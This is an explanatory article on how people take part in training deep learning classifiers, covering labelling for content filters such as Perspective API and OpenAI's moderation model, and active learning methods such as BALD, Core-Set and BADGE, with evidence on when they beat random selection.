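# People in the training of deep learning models: active learning, adversarial training and the labelling of uncertain data

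## Where people enter the training of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of examples. The method is called deep learning when the network has many layers of parameters between input and output, and it underlies today's systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and writing text. The right answers very often come from people, who decide, for example, whether a scan shows a tumour or a comment is abusive.

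These decisions usually continue after the first batch. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes model development as a cycle in which developers prepare data, fit a model to it, then change the process to improve the result. Engineers say that a system has a "human in the loop" when people keep supplying judgements throughout this cycle.

A filter for hostile comments shows where people enter the training of a neural network. Such a filter is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, here "hostile" and "not hostile". Two real filters are documented in enough detail to serve as examples. One is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*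 gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. The other is OpenAI's moderation model, which screens text for hate, harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built.

### From raw comments to a trained filter

The work starts with collecting comments. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon gathered more than 100,000 from English Wikipedia and had people label them for personal attacks. Perspective grew out of that collaboration. According to *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), the first Perspective model trained on 100,000 comments with ten labels each, a million human judgements in all. OpenAI found examples harder to collect because the text it wanted to catch was rare. Only 0.017% of the user prompts it sampled, or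 about two in every 10,000, contained hateful content with threats. For categories with hardly any examples, the team had the language model GPT-3 write some and then labelled them.

Next, someone has to define what counts as hostile. Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment had two conditions: the comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and it is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found that the labelling scheme required only one of the two. A blunt remark that would drive nobody away could therefore enter the training data as toxic, and users could not tell this from the published definition. The wording of the labelling question also matters. Slides from Data Council show that, for a public dataset of about two million comments from the platform Civil Comments, labellers were asked whether a comment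 would make "you" leave, so each answered for one person rather than for readers in general. Other distinctions are policy choices that a labeller could not infer from the comment alone. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) classifies abuse aimed at a religion as hate, but the same abuse aimed at chess players as harassment.

Labellers, who may be anyone from crowd workers to surgeons, then follow the instructions to assign labels to examples. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that for Perspective, between three and ten crowd workers rated each comment, and the label was the share who called it toxic. If six out of ten did, the label was 0.6. This is a soft label, which gives a probability for each class, whereas a hard label names one class and does not record disagreement.

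Developers divide the labelled comments into a training set, which the training procedure uses to adjust the parameters, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how the filter will do on comments it has not met. For every comment the network outputs predicted probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. It might output 0.8 for "hostile" and 0.2 for "not hostile". A formula called the loss then turns the gap between these probabilities and the label into a single number. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy:

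$$L = -\sum_k y_k \ln p_k$$

Here $y_k$ is the label's probability for class $k$, and $p_k$ is the network's. Suppose the hard label is "hostile". Then $y$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the other, so only one term of the sum is nonzero, and the loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. The loss grows as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class. If the network had given "hostile" a probability of 0.1, the loss would have been $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$, about ten times as large.

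Training computes the average loss on a small batch of comments, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch. OpenAI's team started with a GPT model already trained on a large body of text and made at most three passes through the labelled examples. The procedure relies on the label to determine whether a comment is hostile, so if a labeller makes a mistake, training shifts the parameters towards the wrong answer.

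### What the tests measure

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the most probable class matches the label. It can be very misleading when a class is rare. In one of OpenAI's random samples, 96.57% of the texts were harmless, so a filter that flagged nothing would be almost 97% accurate. Markov and colleagues report a stricter measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that are flagged. The area, at most 1, summarises the trade-off between them across all possible cut-offs. Wulczyn and colleagues instead measured how many crowd workers it would take to match their classifier, and found it as good as the pooled judgement of three. This comparison makes it clear that a test set is a record of human opinion.

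Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a calibrated filter gives a set of comments a 0.9 probability of being hostile, nine in ten of them should be hostile. In an older comparison, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective when it rated content 90% likely to be toxic. Some of that gap may come from participants who judged differently from Jigsaw's original labellers. But Hartmann and colleagues also point to the scores, which Jigsaw normalised against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right on that balanced set, with nine hostile comments for every harmless one. On a site where one comment in twenty is hostile, harmless comments are nineteen times as common as hostile ones, so the same score would go with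 nine hostile comments for every nineteen harmless, and only about 32% of the comments with that score would be hostile. A moderator who deleted them all would remove about twice as many harmless comments as hostile ones.

Robustness means how well accuracy holds when inputs differ from the training data, and the word covers three rather different situations.

The text a model is used on often differs from the text it was trained on. The public datasets available to OpenAI for its content filter consisted mostly of short texts from places such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while the texts in its own traffic were much longer. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hateful content on that traffic, by the precision-recall measure. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.551, and adding another 60,000 labelled texts from the traffic itself raised it to 0.843.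 The score for self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.621. The largest gains came from having people label the kind of text the filter would be used on.

A computed perturbation is a change to the input, usually a small one, that an algorithm finds by searching for changes that alter the model's output. In text, the simplest case is a word swap. For example, a model that rates film reviews may treat "a short and moving film" differently from "a short and moving movie", though no reader would.

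In a human attack, a person tries to get past the filter, for instance by typing "D3ath" for "death". Markov and colleagues concede that their model handled such spellings poorly. A filter can do well against one of these three and fail against another, so readers learn very little from a claim that a model is "robust" unless it specifies which one is meant.

### Finding failures and starting again

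Perspective's best-known failure was raising false alarms on comments that mentioned race, religion or gender. It scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, for example. Users found the problem even though the model had done well on its test set and Jigsaw had audited the labels. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the fault to the training set, where most comments with identity terms really were toxic. Every label could be correct and the training set would still be flawed, because it held too few harmless comments that used the same terms. A test set drawn from the same source would presumably have had the same gap.

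Developers can fix a failure like this by adding the missing examples and retraining, but the new model's scores may not be comparable with the old one's. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers ran a later version of Perspective on the same texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without issuing version numbers or a change log.

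### Three jobs for people in the cycle

In active learning, an initial model chooses which comments people label next. It chooses from a pool of unlabelled comments, using a formula called an acquisition function to score each comment by how useful its label should be. OpenAI's team sent labellers a mixture of randomly chosen texts, texts with high scores for a category, and texts with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. In a trial of this mixture, about 40% of the chosen texts fell into at least one undesired category, against 3.4% of texts picked at random, so labellers spent less of their time on harmless text. These figures don't measure how much the model improves per label, which is harder to determine.

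People can also try to make the model fail. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) calls this "Trick the Model". People invent or edit inputs, looking especially for cases where the model is confident and wrong, and then supply training examples to correct those errors. An adversarial example is an input made to cause an error while people still agree on its correct label, and adversarial training is training on such inputs. OpenAI's staff tried to trick each new version of their filter before release. They found that a "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets, and that the word "black" did the same even in a sentence about cats. So they wrote templates of insults and filled in the subject either with a group of people, which made a hateful example, or with an object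 such as a black blanket, which made a harmless one. Templates of this kind produced the 69,000 artificial examples mentioned above.

The remaining job is to judge comments on which careful, competent labellers still disagree. OpenAI and Jigsaw handled these in nearly opposite ways. OpenAI held regular sessions on borderline cases, and on cases where outside labellers and its own auditors had disagreed, and rewrote the instructions so that the next labeller would decide the same way. Jigsaw kept the disagreement and used it as the label. Which approach is better depends on why the labellers disagree. Clearer instructions will remove disagreement caused by vague ones, but if people sincerely differ over what is insulting, they only determine whose interpretation the labels follow. Markov and colleagues themselves call the boundaries of their categories inherently subjective.

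### Who these people are and what they can change

Crowd workers do short paid tasks through an online platform. Each can change one label at a time, often as one vote among several, and has no direct say over the question. Contractors on longer engagements can have more influence if developers listen to them. At OpenAI, for example, disagreements between outside labellers and auditors led to new instructions. Domain experts such as doctors and lawyers can supply labels that nobody else could give reliably. They can also tell developers which features of a case matter (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023, *FeedbackLogs*).

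Whoever writes the instructions has far more power over the labels than any individual labeller. In Jigsaw's scheme, for example, the choice between "and" and "or" could affect every label.

Users and other people affected by the model mostly become involved after its release, when they encounter its mistakes. Some systems let them correct an output immediately, and some forums send the posts the model is least certain about to a human moderator. Otherwise, a developer has to act on their complaints. According to Barker and colleagues, the developer might respond by changing the dataset, the loss function, the parameters, the interface, the documentation, or the rules about where the model may be used. Regulators and internal review boards can press for any of these changes, whereas labellers directly influence only the dataset.

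### Language models still need this work

Large language models get most of their training from text that nobody labelled for the purpose, but Anthropic still uses human judgement. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference selection means choosing the better of several model answers, often where no answer is clearly right, and adversarial testing means trying to make the model fail. The card does not give the number of workers or judgements, so we don't know how much of the model's behaviour depends on them.

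The market for such work is large and has moved towards expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of general-purpose models. These figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Mercor is also preparing for a time when companies buy fewer human ratings. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs simulated software environments where models can learn by completing tasks.

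## How a model chooses the examples people label

Active learning is for problems where unlabelled examples are plentiful but labelling them takes a lot of time or money. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) gives an extreme case from speech, where a trained linguist can take nearly seven hours to mark the individual sounds in one minute of a recording. If people can label only a small share of the examples, it matters which ones they label.

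### The loop

Most active learning systems follow the same procedure:

1. Draw a small seed set from the pool, usually at random, and have people label it.
2. Train the model on the labelled examples.
3. Score every example left in the pool with the acquisition function.
4. Select a batch. The simplest rule takes the examples with the highest scores.
5. Have people label the batch, and move it from the pool to the training set.
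6. Retrain the model on everything labelled so far.
7. Stop if the budget has run out or the model is good enough. Otherwise go back to step 3.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) ran this loop to train a classifier to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Their seed set had 30 comments, balanced between the two classes and spread evenly over the accounts of six political parties. In each of ten rounds the acquisition function selected 50 more, for a total of 530. They retrained the classifier from scratch after every round, which is common. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) found that retraining from scratch helped the model improve. It also makes each round's selection depend less on chance effects in the previous training run.

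In the TikTok study, crowd workers labelled 3,800 comments beforehand, and the program revealed each label only when the loop selected that comment. Experiments on standard datasets simulate labellers in the same way. They can measure how many labels a method uses, but they leave out the delays and fatigue of real labelling.

The procedure also relies on simplifying assumptions, three of which Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) list in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*: each example has one correct label, labellers supply it without error, and all labels cost the same. Comments on which careful people disagree violate at least the first assumption, and some acquisition functions tend to select those comments.

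A model can generate examples for people to label instead of selecting real ones from a pool, but people may not be able to label what it generates. Settles recounts an experiment from 1992 in which Lang and Baum had a model generate images of handwritten characters. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol, so people could not label them sensibly.

Early methods selected one example per round. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that deep networks need batches because a single new label has no measurable effect on a large network and every round requires a full training run. Batches are also easier on the labellers. Kirsch and colleagues describe a hospital that labels one example at a time, where a specialist labels an MRI scan, the model retrains, and someone then has to call in a specialist for the next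 scan.

### Scoring uncertainty with one model

The simplest acquisition functions use only the probabilities that the current model outputs. Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the class probabilities for an example $x$, sorted from largest to smallest. Settles gives three measures:

$$\text{least confidence}(x) = 1 - p_1$$

$$\text{margin}(x) = p_1 - p_2$$

$$\text{entropy}(x) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

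Least confidence is the model's estimate of the chance that its top class is wrong, and the loop selects examples where it is high. Margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely classes, and the loop selects examples where it is small. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over all the classes, and the loop selects examples where it is high. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and, with three classes, at most $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

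With two classes the three measures always agree, since each favours the example whose probability is closest to 0.5. With three or more they can disagree. Suppose a moderation model sorts comments into hate, harassment and harmless, and has to choose between two of them:

| | Item A | Item B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | |
| Least confidence (high is uncertain) | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
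| Margin (low is uncertain) | 0.01 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy (high is uncertain) | 0.74 | 1.09 | B |

The model gives item A almost no probability of being harmless and splits the rest almost evenly between hate and harassment. Margin uses only the gap between the top two classes, which is very small for item A, so it selects A. Least confidence uses only the probability of the top class, so it selects item B, where that probability is 0.40 rather than 0.50. Entropy uses the whole distribution. It also selects B, because B's distribution is nearly flat, while A's has one class with almost no probability, which lowers its entropy.

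The better choice depends on the developer's aim. A label for A would help the model separate two classes it confuses, so Settles suggests margin for reducing wrong classifications. He suggests entropy for reducing cross-entropy loss, which also penalises poor probabilities. The comparisons he cites gave mixed results.

The weakness of all these measures is that they rely on the model's probabilities, which Sener and Savarese regard as a poor guide to a deep network's uncertainty. If a filter is confident and wrong, as Perspective could be about harmless comments that mentioned being gay, an uncertainty score won't flag those comments for labelling.

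### Lack of data and ambiguity in the example

Suppose a filter gives each of two comments a 0.5 probability of being hostile. One uses slang that isn't in the training set, and a few labelled examples would settle how to treat it. The other is just the word "typical", and nobody could tell whether it is an insult without the rest of the conversation. More labels for comments like this would not make the filter's prediction more certain.

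Researchers call the uncertainty about the slang epistemic and the uncertainty about "typical" aleatoric. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) explains that epistemic uncertainty arises when there is too little data to determine the model's parameters. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the example itself, or from how people observe and label it. Entropy combines the two. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) points to small demonstrations in which an entropy rule kept selecting examples from regions where the labels were inherently noisy.

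One can separate them by training several models on the same data and comparing their predictions. If the data had determined the answer, all the models would have learned it, so disagreement suggests that a label would be informative. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) introduced this idea, selecting the example on which a committee of models disagreed most. In the two toy problems it analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of labels, and much more slowly when the examples were chosen at random.

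Houlsby and colleagues turned this into a score called BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It estimates how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters. With $T$ sampled models, where model $t$ outputs the probabilities $p^{(t)}$ and $H$ stands for entropy, the score is

$$\text{BALD}(x) \approx H\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{(t)}\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\!\left[p^{(t)}\right]$$

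The left-hand term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes both kinds of uncertainty. The right-hand term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which is high when each model's own prediction is uncertain. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the models.

Suppose there are four sampled models and two classes. If all four models assign a comment a probability of 0.5 for "hostile", the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model's own entropy is also 0.69, so the score is 0. If two models assign another comment 0.99 and the other two assign it 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy still 0.69, but each model's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of only 0.056. The score is about 0.64 nats, close to the maximum for two classes. Plain entropy, computed from the averaged prediction, would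 rank the two comments equally.

Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model for which these quantities are fairly easy to compute. Training dozens of separate deep networks in every round would take a lot of computation. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, avoided this by using dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of a network's units during training. They left dropout on while scoring the pool, so that each pass through the network uses a different random subset of units and acts as a different sampled model. One trained network can therefore supply the whole committee.

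One line of algebra turns the BALD formula above into a committee measure from 1998. That measure, which Settles describes, averages how far each committee member's probabilities lie from the committee's consensus, using a standard distance between distributions called Kullback-Leibler divergence.

BALD relies on the sampled models differing wherever the data allows them to. Dropout may not produce these differences, so *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* proposes adding an ensemble of separately trained networks. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also does not always help. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues needed 335 labels to reach 5% error with BALD, but only 295 with a form of least confidence applied to the averaged predictions. The gap is small for an average of three runs. However, most of these digits are easy for people to read, so BALD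 probably had little ambiguity to screen out.

### Why the top-scored batch repeats itself

Similar examples get similar scores. If one misspelt insult confuses the filter, forty comments with the same misspelling will confuse it about as much, and they may fill most of a batch of 50, even though one or two labels would have been enough to teach the model that spelling. Each score is right for its comment on its own, but the loop adds the scores up as though every comment held separate information.

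The four models above show the size of the mistake. Suppose the pool holds two copies of the comment they disagree on, which two models put at 0.99 and two at 0.01. BALD scores each copy at 0.64 nats, or 1.27 for the pair. But the first label nearly settles which two models are right. Computed jointly, the two labels carry about 0.68 nats, so the second copy adds only 0.04.

BatchBALD, the method of Kirsch and colleagues, uses this joint calculation to build the batch one example at a time, each time adding the example that most increases the information in the whole batch. They prove that this batch scores at least 63% as high as the best possible one. The exact calculation covers every combination of labels the batch could receive, which is ten billion combinations for ten examples with ten classes. After about four examples, the method therefore switches to a random sample of the combinations.

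The BatchBALD paper tested this problem on a version of MNIST with three slightly noisy copies of every image, selecting ten images per round. Ordinary BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD kept working well. Real pools seldom contain exact triplicates, but those drawn from comment sections contain many copied slogans and stock insults.

### Core-Set: covering the pool

Other methods ignore uncertainty and spread the labels across the dataset. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) distinguishes two properties that these methods select for. Diversity is how much the examples in a batch differ from each other, and representativeness is how much of the dataset a single example resembles.

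Core-Set, the method of Sener and Savarese, aims to leave no unlabelled example far from a labelled one. "Far" refers to distance in the network's final fully connected layer, where each example is a list of numbers and examples that the network treats alike lie close together. The basic version works as follows:

1. For each example in the pool, find the distance to its nearest labelled example.
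2. Select the example for which this distance is largest.
3. Count that example as labelled and update the distances.
4. Repeat until the batch is full, then send it to the labellers.

If a labelled example lies at 0 on a line and unlabelled ones lie at 1, 4, 9 and 10, Core-Set selects 10 first. The example at 9 is then only 1 away from a selected one, so Core-Set selects 4 next. After these two selections, every example lies within 1 of a labelled or selected one. Selecting by uncertainty could easily have picked both 9 and 10.

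The largest remaining distance is called the covering radius. Sener and Savarese prove that, under certain conditions, it limits how much worse the model's average loss can be on the whole dataset than on the labelled examples. A new label doesn't improve this guarantee unless it shrinks the radius. The conditions include zero training loss and a loss function other than the cross-entropy they trained with, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee its results in their experiments. The simple procedure above always finds a radius at most twice the smallest possible. A slower solver did somewhat better, but took about four minutes per batch, compared with two seconds for the simple procedure.

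Choosing the farthest example risks choosing junk, such as a comment of random characters, so the slower solver leaves up to one example in 10,000 uncovered. A more basic limitation is that Core-Set will use labels on regions where the model is already right. It also relies on distances the network has learned, which aren't very informative if the network has learned little. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that selecting for variety alone could be harmful in that case.

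### BADGE: uncertainty and variety together

Ash and colleagues designed BADGE to get both properties from one calculation. It uses the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that gives, for each parameter, how strongly and in which direction a training example would push it. An example with a long gradient would change the model a lot. Settles had described an earlier method that selected the examples with the longest expected gradients, averaged over all the labels a person might give. BADGE replaces that average with a guess:

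1. For each example in the pool, take the model's most probable class as if it were the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label, using only the parameters of the last layer.
3. Treat each gradient as the position of its example in space.
4. Pick examples one at a time at random. Once some are in the batch, make each remaining example's chance proportional to its squared distance from the nearest one picked.
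5. When the batch is full, request the real labels.

The gradient has one block of numbers for each class $i$:

$$(g_x)_i = \left(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = \hat{y}]\right) z(x)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the guessed class, $\mathbb{1}[i = \hat{y}]$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and $z(x)$ is the vector of inputs to the last layer. The multipliers are (−0.50, 0.49, 0.01) for item A in the table and (−0.60, 0.30, 0.30) for item B. If $z(x)$ has the same length for both, their gradients have relative lengths of 0.70 and 0.73. On the same scale, the gradient for an example with probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) would have a length of 0.02.

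So examples that the model is sure about lie close together near zero, and once the batch contains one of them, the others have almost no chance of being picked. Uncertain examples lie further out, in directions that depend on their content and on which classes the model confuses. An exact copy of a selected comment is at distance zero from it and cannot be picked. The guessed label may be wrong, but Ash and colleagues prove that any other label would have produced a gradient at least as long, so the guess never overstates how much an example would change the model.

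In the BADGE experiments, variety often helped more in early rounds and uncertainty more in later ones, and BADGE did about as well as whichever was better at the time. Developers using BADGE don't have to set a balance between the two, which is useful because trying out several settings would mean paying for several sets of labels.

### Selection methods in 2025 and 2026

Many of these methods are still in use. Hakimi and colleagues chose entropy, BALD, Core-Set and BADGE as their four acquisition functions, and *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) presents a new selection rule that still uses dropout to sample models. According to *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), no single function is best in every setting. The ranking changes with the size of the dataset and the labelling budget, and recent work has turned to choosing among acquisition functions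 while the loop is running.

*BoSS* (2026) collects candidate batches from several selection strategies and keeps the batch that improves the model's performance most. Settles described a similar goal under the name expected error reduction, which estimates how much each possible label would lower future errors. That method required retraining the model for every candidate and every label it might receive, so it was rarely practical beyond simple two-class problems. BoSS saves work by comparing whole batches. However, it is an oracle, meaning that it uses correct labels a real project would not have yet, so its purpose is to show how much practical methods could improve.

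### Cold start

The model that scores examples is trained on the labels collected so far, and in the first round there are hardly any. This is called the cold-start problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Active Deep Learning* that a deep network's parameters vary with the seed set and that its predictive ability is very uncertain. The first batch chosen for labelling therefore depends heavily on which examples happened to be in the seed set, and that batch affects the next model.

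Rare classes make this worse. In OpenAI's random sample, 3.4% of texts were undesirable. At that rate, a random seed set of 30 would contain no undesirable texts about 35% of the time, and the model would have no examples of the class to learn from. The TikTok study avoided this problem by using a balanced seed set, but Hakimi and colleagues could draw one only because they already had the labels.

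A developer without labels can also use a larger random seed set. Methods that favour variety are often safer in the early rounds, provided that the network starts from useful features, as a pretrained one usually does. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) uses a pretrained language model instead of the untrained classifier. It measures how poorly the model predicts the words of each text, which requires no labels, and selects a varied set of texts on that basis. *STENCIL* (2024) is aimed at rare classes. It searches the pool for texts similar to a few samples of the class, and people then label the texts it finds. It will therefore tend to find the kinds of hostility that the samples already contain.

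### When to stop

The usual rule is to stop labelling when the money runs out. Gruber and colleagues mention one alternative, to stop when the model reaches a target accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires a separate set of labelled examples, and those labels also cost money. Hakimi and colleagues collected 4,350 judgements for the 1,200 comments they used for development and testing, while the active learning loop used at most 530. The study also used the test comments for other comparisons, but a project that counts only its training labels will understate its costs.

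A small test set makes the rule unreliable. With 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a loop that checks it after every round will probably reach its target early by luck. With 1,000 examples, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

Other stopping rules need no extra labels. The documentation of small-text, a software library for active learning on text, cites a method that Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker published in 2009. The method compares successive models on the same examples and ends the loop once further labels hardly change the predictions. The developer still has to decide how small a change should end the loop, and a stricter threshold means labelling more examples for a smaller gain.

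Stable predictions can also be wrong. If the model's predictions for some group of comments are wrong but have high confidence, an uncertainty score will not select those comments, so no new label will correct the error and the predictions will stabilise without being fixed. Labelling a random sample from the pool before stopping is a sensible check, since it can include comments that the acquisition function would never have chosen.

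## Whether chosen examples beat randomly drawn ones

The simplest alternative to active learning is to have people label examples drawn at random from the pool. Random selection needs no acquisition function and no retraining between rounds, so active learning has to save enough labels to justify the extra work. Researchers have compared the two in hundreds of experiments, with contradictory results. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured the saving and how carefully they trained the models.

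### Measuring the saving

The basic tool is the learning curve, a plot of the model's accuracy against the number of labels. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026) reviewed 449 papers on active learning in *The Speed-up Factor*, nearly all from six large AI conferences. Of the 306 that tested a selection method in experiments, 271 showed learning curves. The most important comparison is with random selection, which 241 of the 306 included and about one in five left out.

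Researchers can summarise the curves by comparing accuracy at a fixed budget, as 169 of the papers did, or the number of labels needed to reach a target accuracy, as only 26 did. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same curves. In one experiment in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random selection ended at 61.9% accuracy and BADGE at 64.6%, a gain of 2.7 points. BADGE passed 61.9% after using roughly 64% of the budget, so it needed over a third fewer labels to match random selection's final accuracy. Learning curves flatten as labels accumulate, so a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large number of labels.

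The area under the curve takes every round into account, but it depends on when the experiment ends. Suppose active learning averages 80% accuracy over the first 500 labels and random selection averages 72%, a ratio of 1.11. If both then stay at 90% for another 1,500 labels, the ratio over all 2,000 labels falls to 1.02, although the early advantage is unchanged.

Kath and colleagues propose a measure that is less sensitive to the stopping point. Their speed-up factor is the number of labels a method needs to match random selection, divided by the number random selection needs. They fit a curve of the same shape to both sets of results, for example

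$$\text{score}(x) \approx a\left(1 - e^{\,c - x/b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the number of labels added to the seed set, $a$ is the score with the whole pool labelled, and $c$ depends on the score at the start. Only $b$ differs between the two selection methods. A larger $b$ means slower progress, so the factor is $b_{\text{method}}/b_{\text{random}}$. If $b$ is 150 for the method and 600 for random selection, the factor is 0.25 and the method needs a quarter as many labels as random selection. Despite the name, lower is better, and a factor of 1.1 means the method needs 10% more labels. The paper advises against using the measure before the model has made at least 20 to 30% of its possible improvement, because chance dominates the earliest part of the curve.

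Whether chosen examples beat random ones can also depend on the score used. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) compares training sets for a model that helps engineers design car-window seals. With 76,000 chosen examples, the model had a higher R² than with 60,000 random ones (0.984 against 0.974), but a larger average error (0.063 against 0.050). R² gives extra weight to large errors, so active learning had reduced the largest errors but made typical predictions slightly worse. None of these scores measures robustness, which matters to a developer who combines active learning with adversarial training.

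### Tuning the random baseline

A model's accuracy depends on its training settings as well as its labels. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the parameters, and regularisation, techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training examples. If researchers use poor settings, a selection method may seem to help when better settings would have produced the same improvement with randomly drawn examples.

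*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) found that most studies did not report how they had chosen their settings, and that many had copied them from experiments with fully labelled data. With modest tuning, the paper's own models reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, where an earlier study had needed 1,000. Tuning therefore cut the number of labels needed to about a fifth, a far larger saving than BADGE's in the example above.

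In a real project, developers can tune the model on their labelled examples, but they can't tune the acquisition function the same way, because each version would choose different examples and people would have to label all of them to find out which version was best. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. Developers have to choose a method based on its results on other people's data, so those results need to remain valid when the data and settings change.

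### Munjal's audit: the gains disappear

Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) tested whether chosen examples beat randomly drawn ones in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*. They had noticed that two studies using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reported accuracies for random selection that differed by 13 points under identical settings.

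One study compared seven selection methods with random selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each method was run 25 times, five times from each of five initial labelled sets. Accuracy varied by 1 to 2.5 points between runs, so a single run could easily have shown a false gain. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labelled, random selection averaged 80.36% and the best of the seven methods 80.25%. No method differed significantly from random selection.

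One of the seven was VAAL, which trains an extra network to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones and selects those that look least like the labelled set. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labelled, VAAL beat random selection by 1.6 points when the researchers trained a particular network with one optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). With another optimiser, VAAL did 0.5 points worse than random selection. Changing the optimiser raised the random baseline by 6 points, so it mattered much more than the selection method.

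Better regularisation had a similar effect. The team distorted the training images at random and averaged the parameters from several points in training. A model trained with both techniques on a random 20% of CIFAR-10 reached 86.2% accuracy, while a model trained without them on 40% reached 82.6%. The techniques also made the differences between selection methods negligible.

This is strong evidence against the gains that earlier papers had reported on these datasets, but the conditions favoured random selection. The classes in both datasets are equally common, and the experiments started with 5,000 labels, so a random draw from CIFAR-10 already contains about 500 examples of every class. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two selection methods tested were up to half a point ahead of random selection in the final round with regularisation, but the team had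 the resources for only one run.

### Rare classes and medical images

Lüth and colleagues covered a wider range of conditions. They tested entropy, BALD, Core-Set and BADGE on five image datasets, starting with as few as five labels per class. They did not use two of the datasets, ISIC-2019 (skin lesions) and MIO-TCD (traffic images), to develop their procedure, so that they could test how the methods would transfer to new problems. In both, some classes are much rarer than others.

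Active learning consistently gave larger gains on the datasets with rare classes, even for networks trained from scratch on few labels. BADGE was the most reliable method and the only one that never did worse than random selection. Entropy and BALD fell below random selection in some of the traffic experiments, and the results on the development datasets had not indicated that this would happen. On CIFAR-100, smaller batches raised BALD from below random selection to about level with it, but hardly affected the other methods.

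Chosen examples have an advantage with rare classes because they include more of the rare cases. At the rates in OpenAI's trial, 500 chosen texts would include about 200 undesired ones, and 500 random texts only 17. Lüth and colleagues' scoring also matters, because on the skin and traffic images they used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Finding more rare examples will help less if a developer cares only about overall accuracy.

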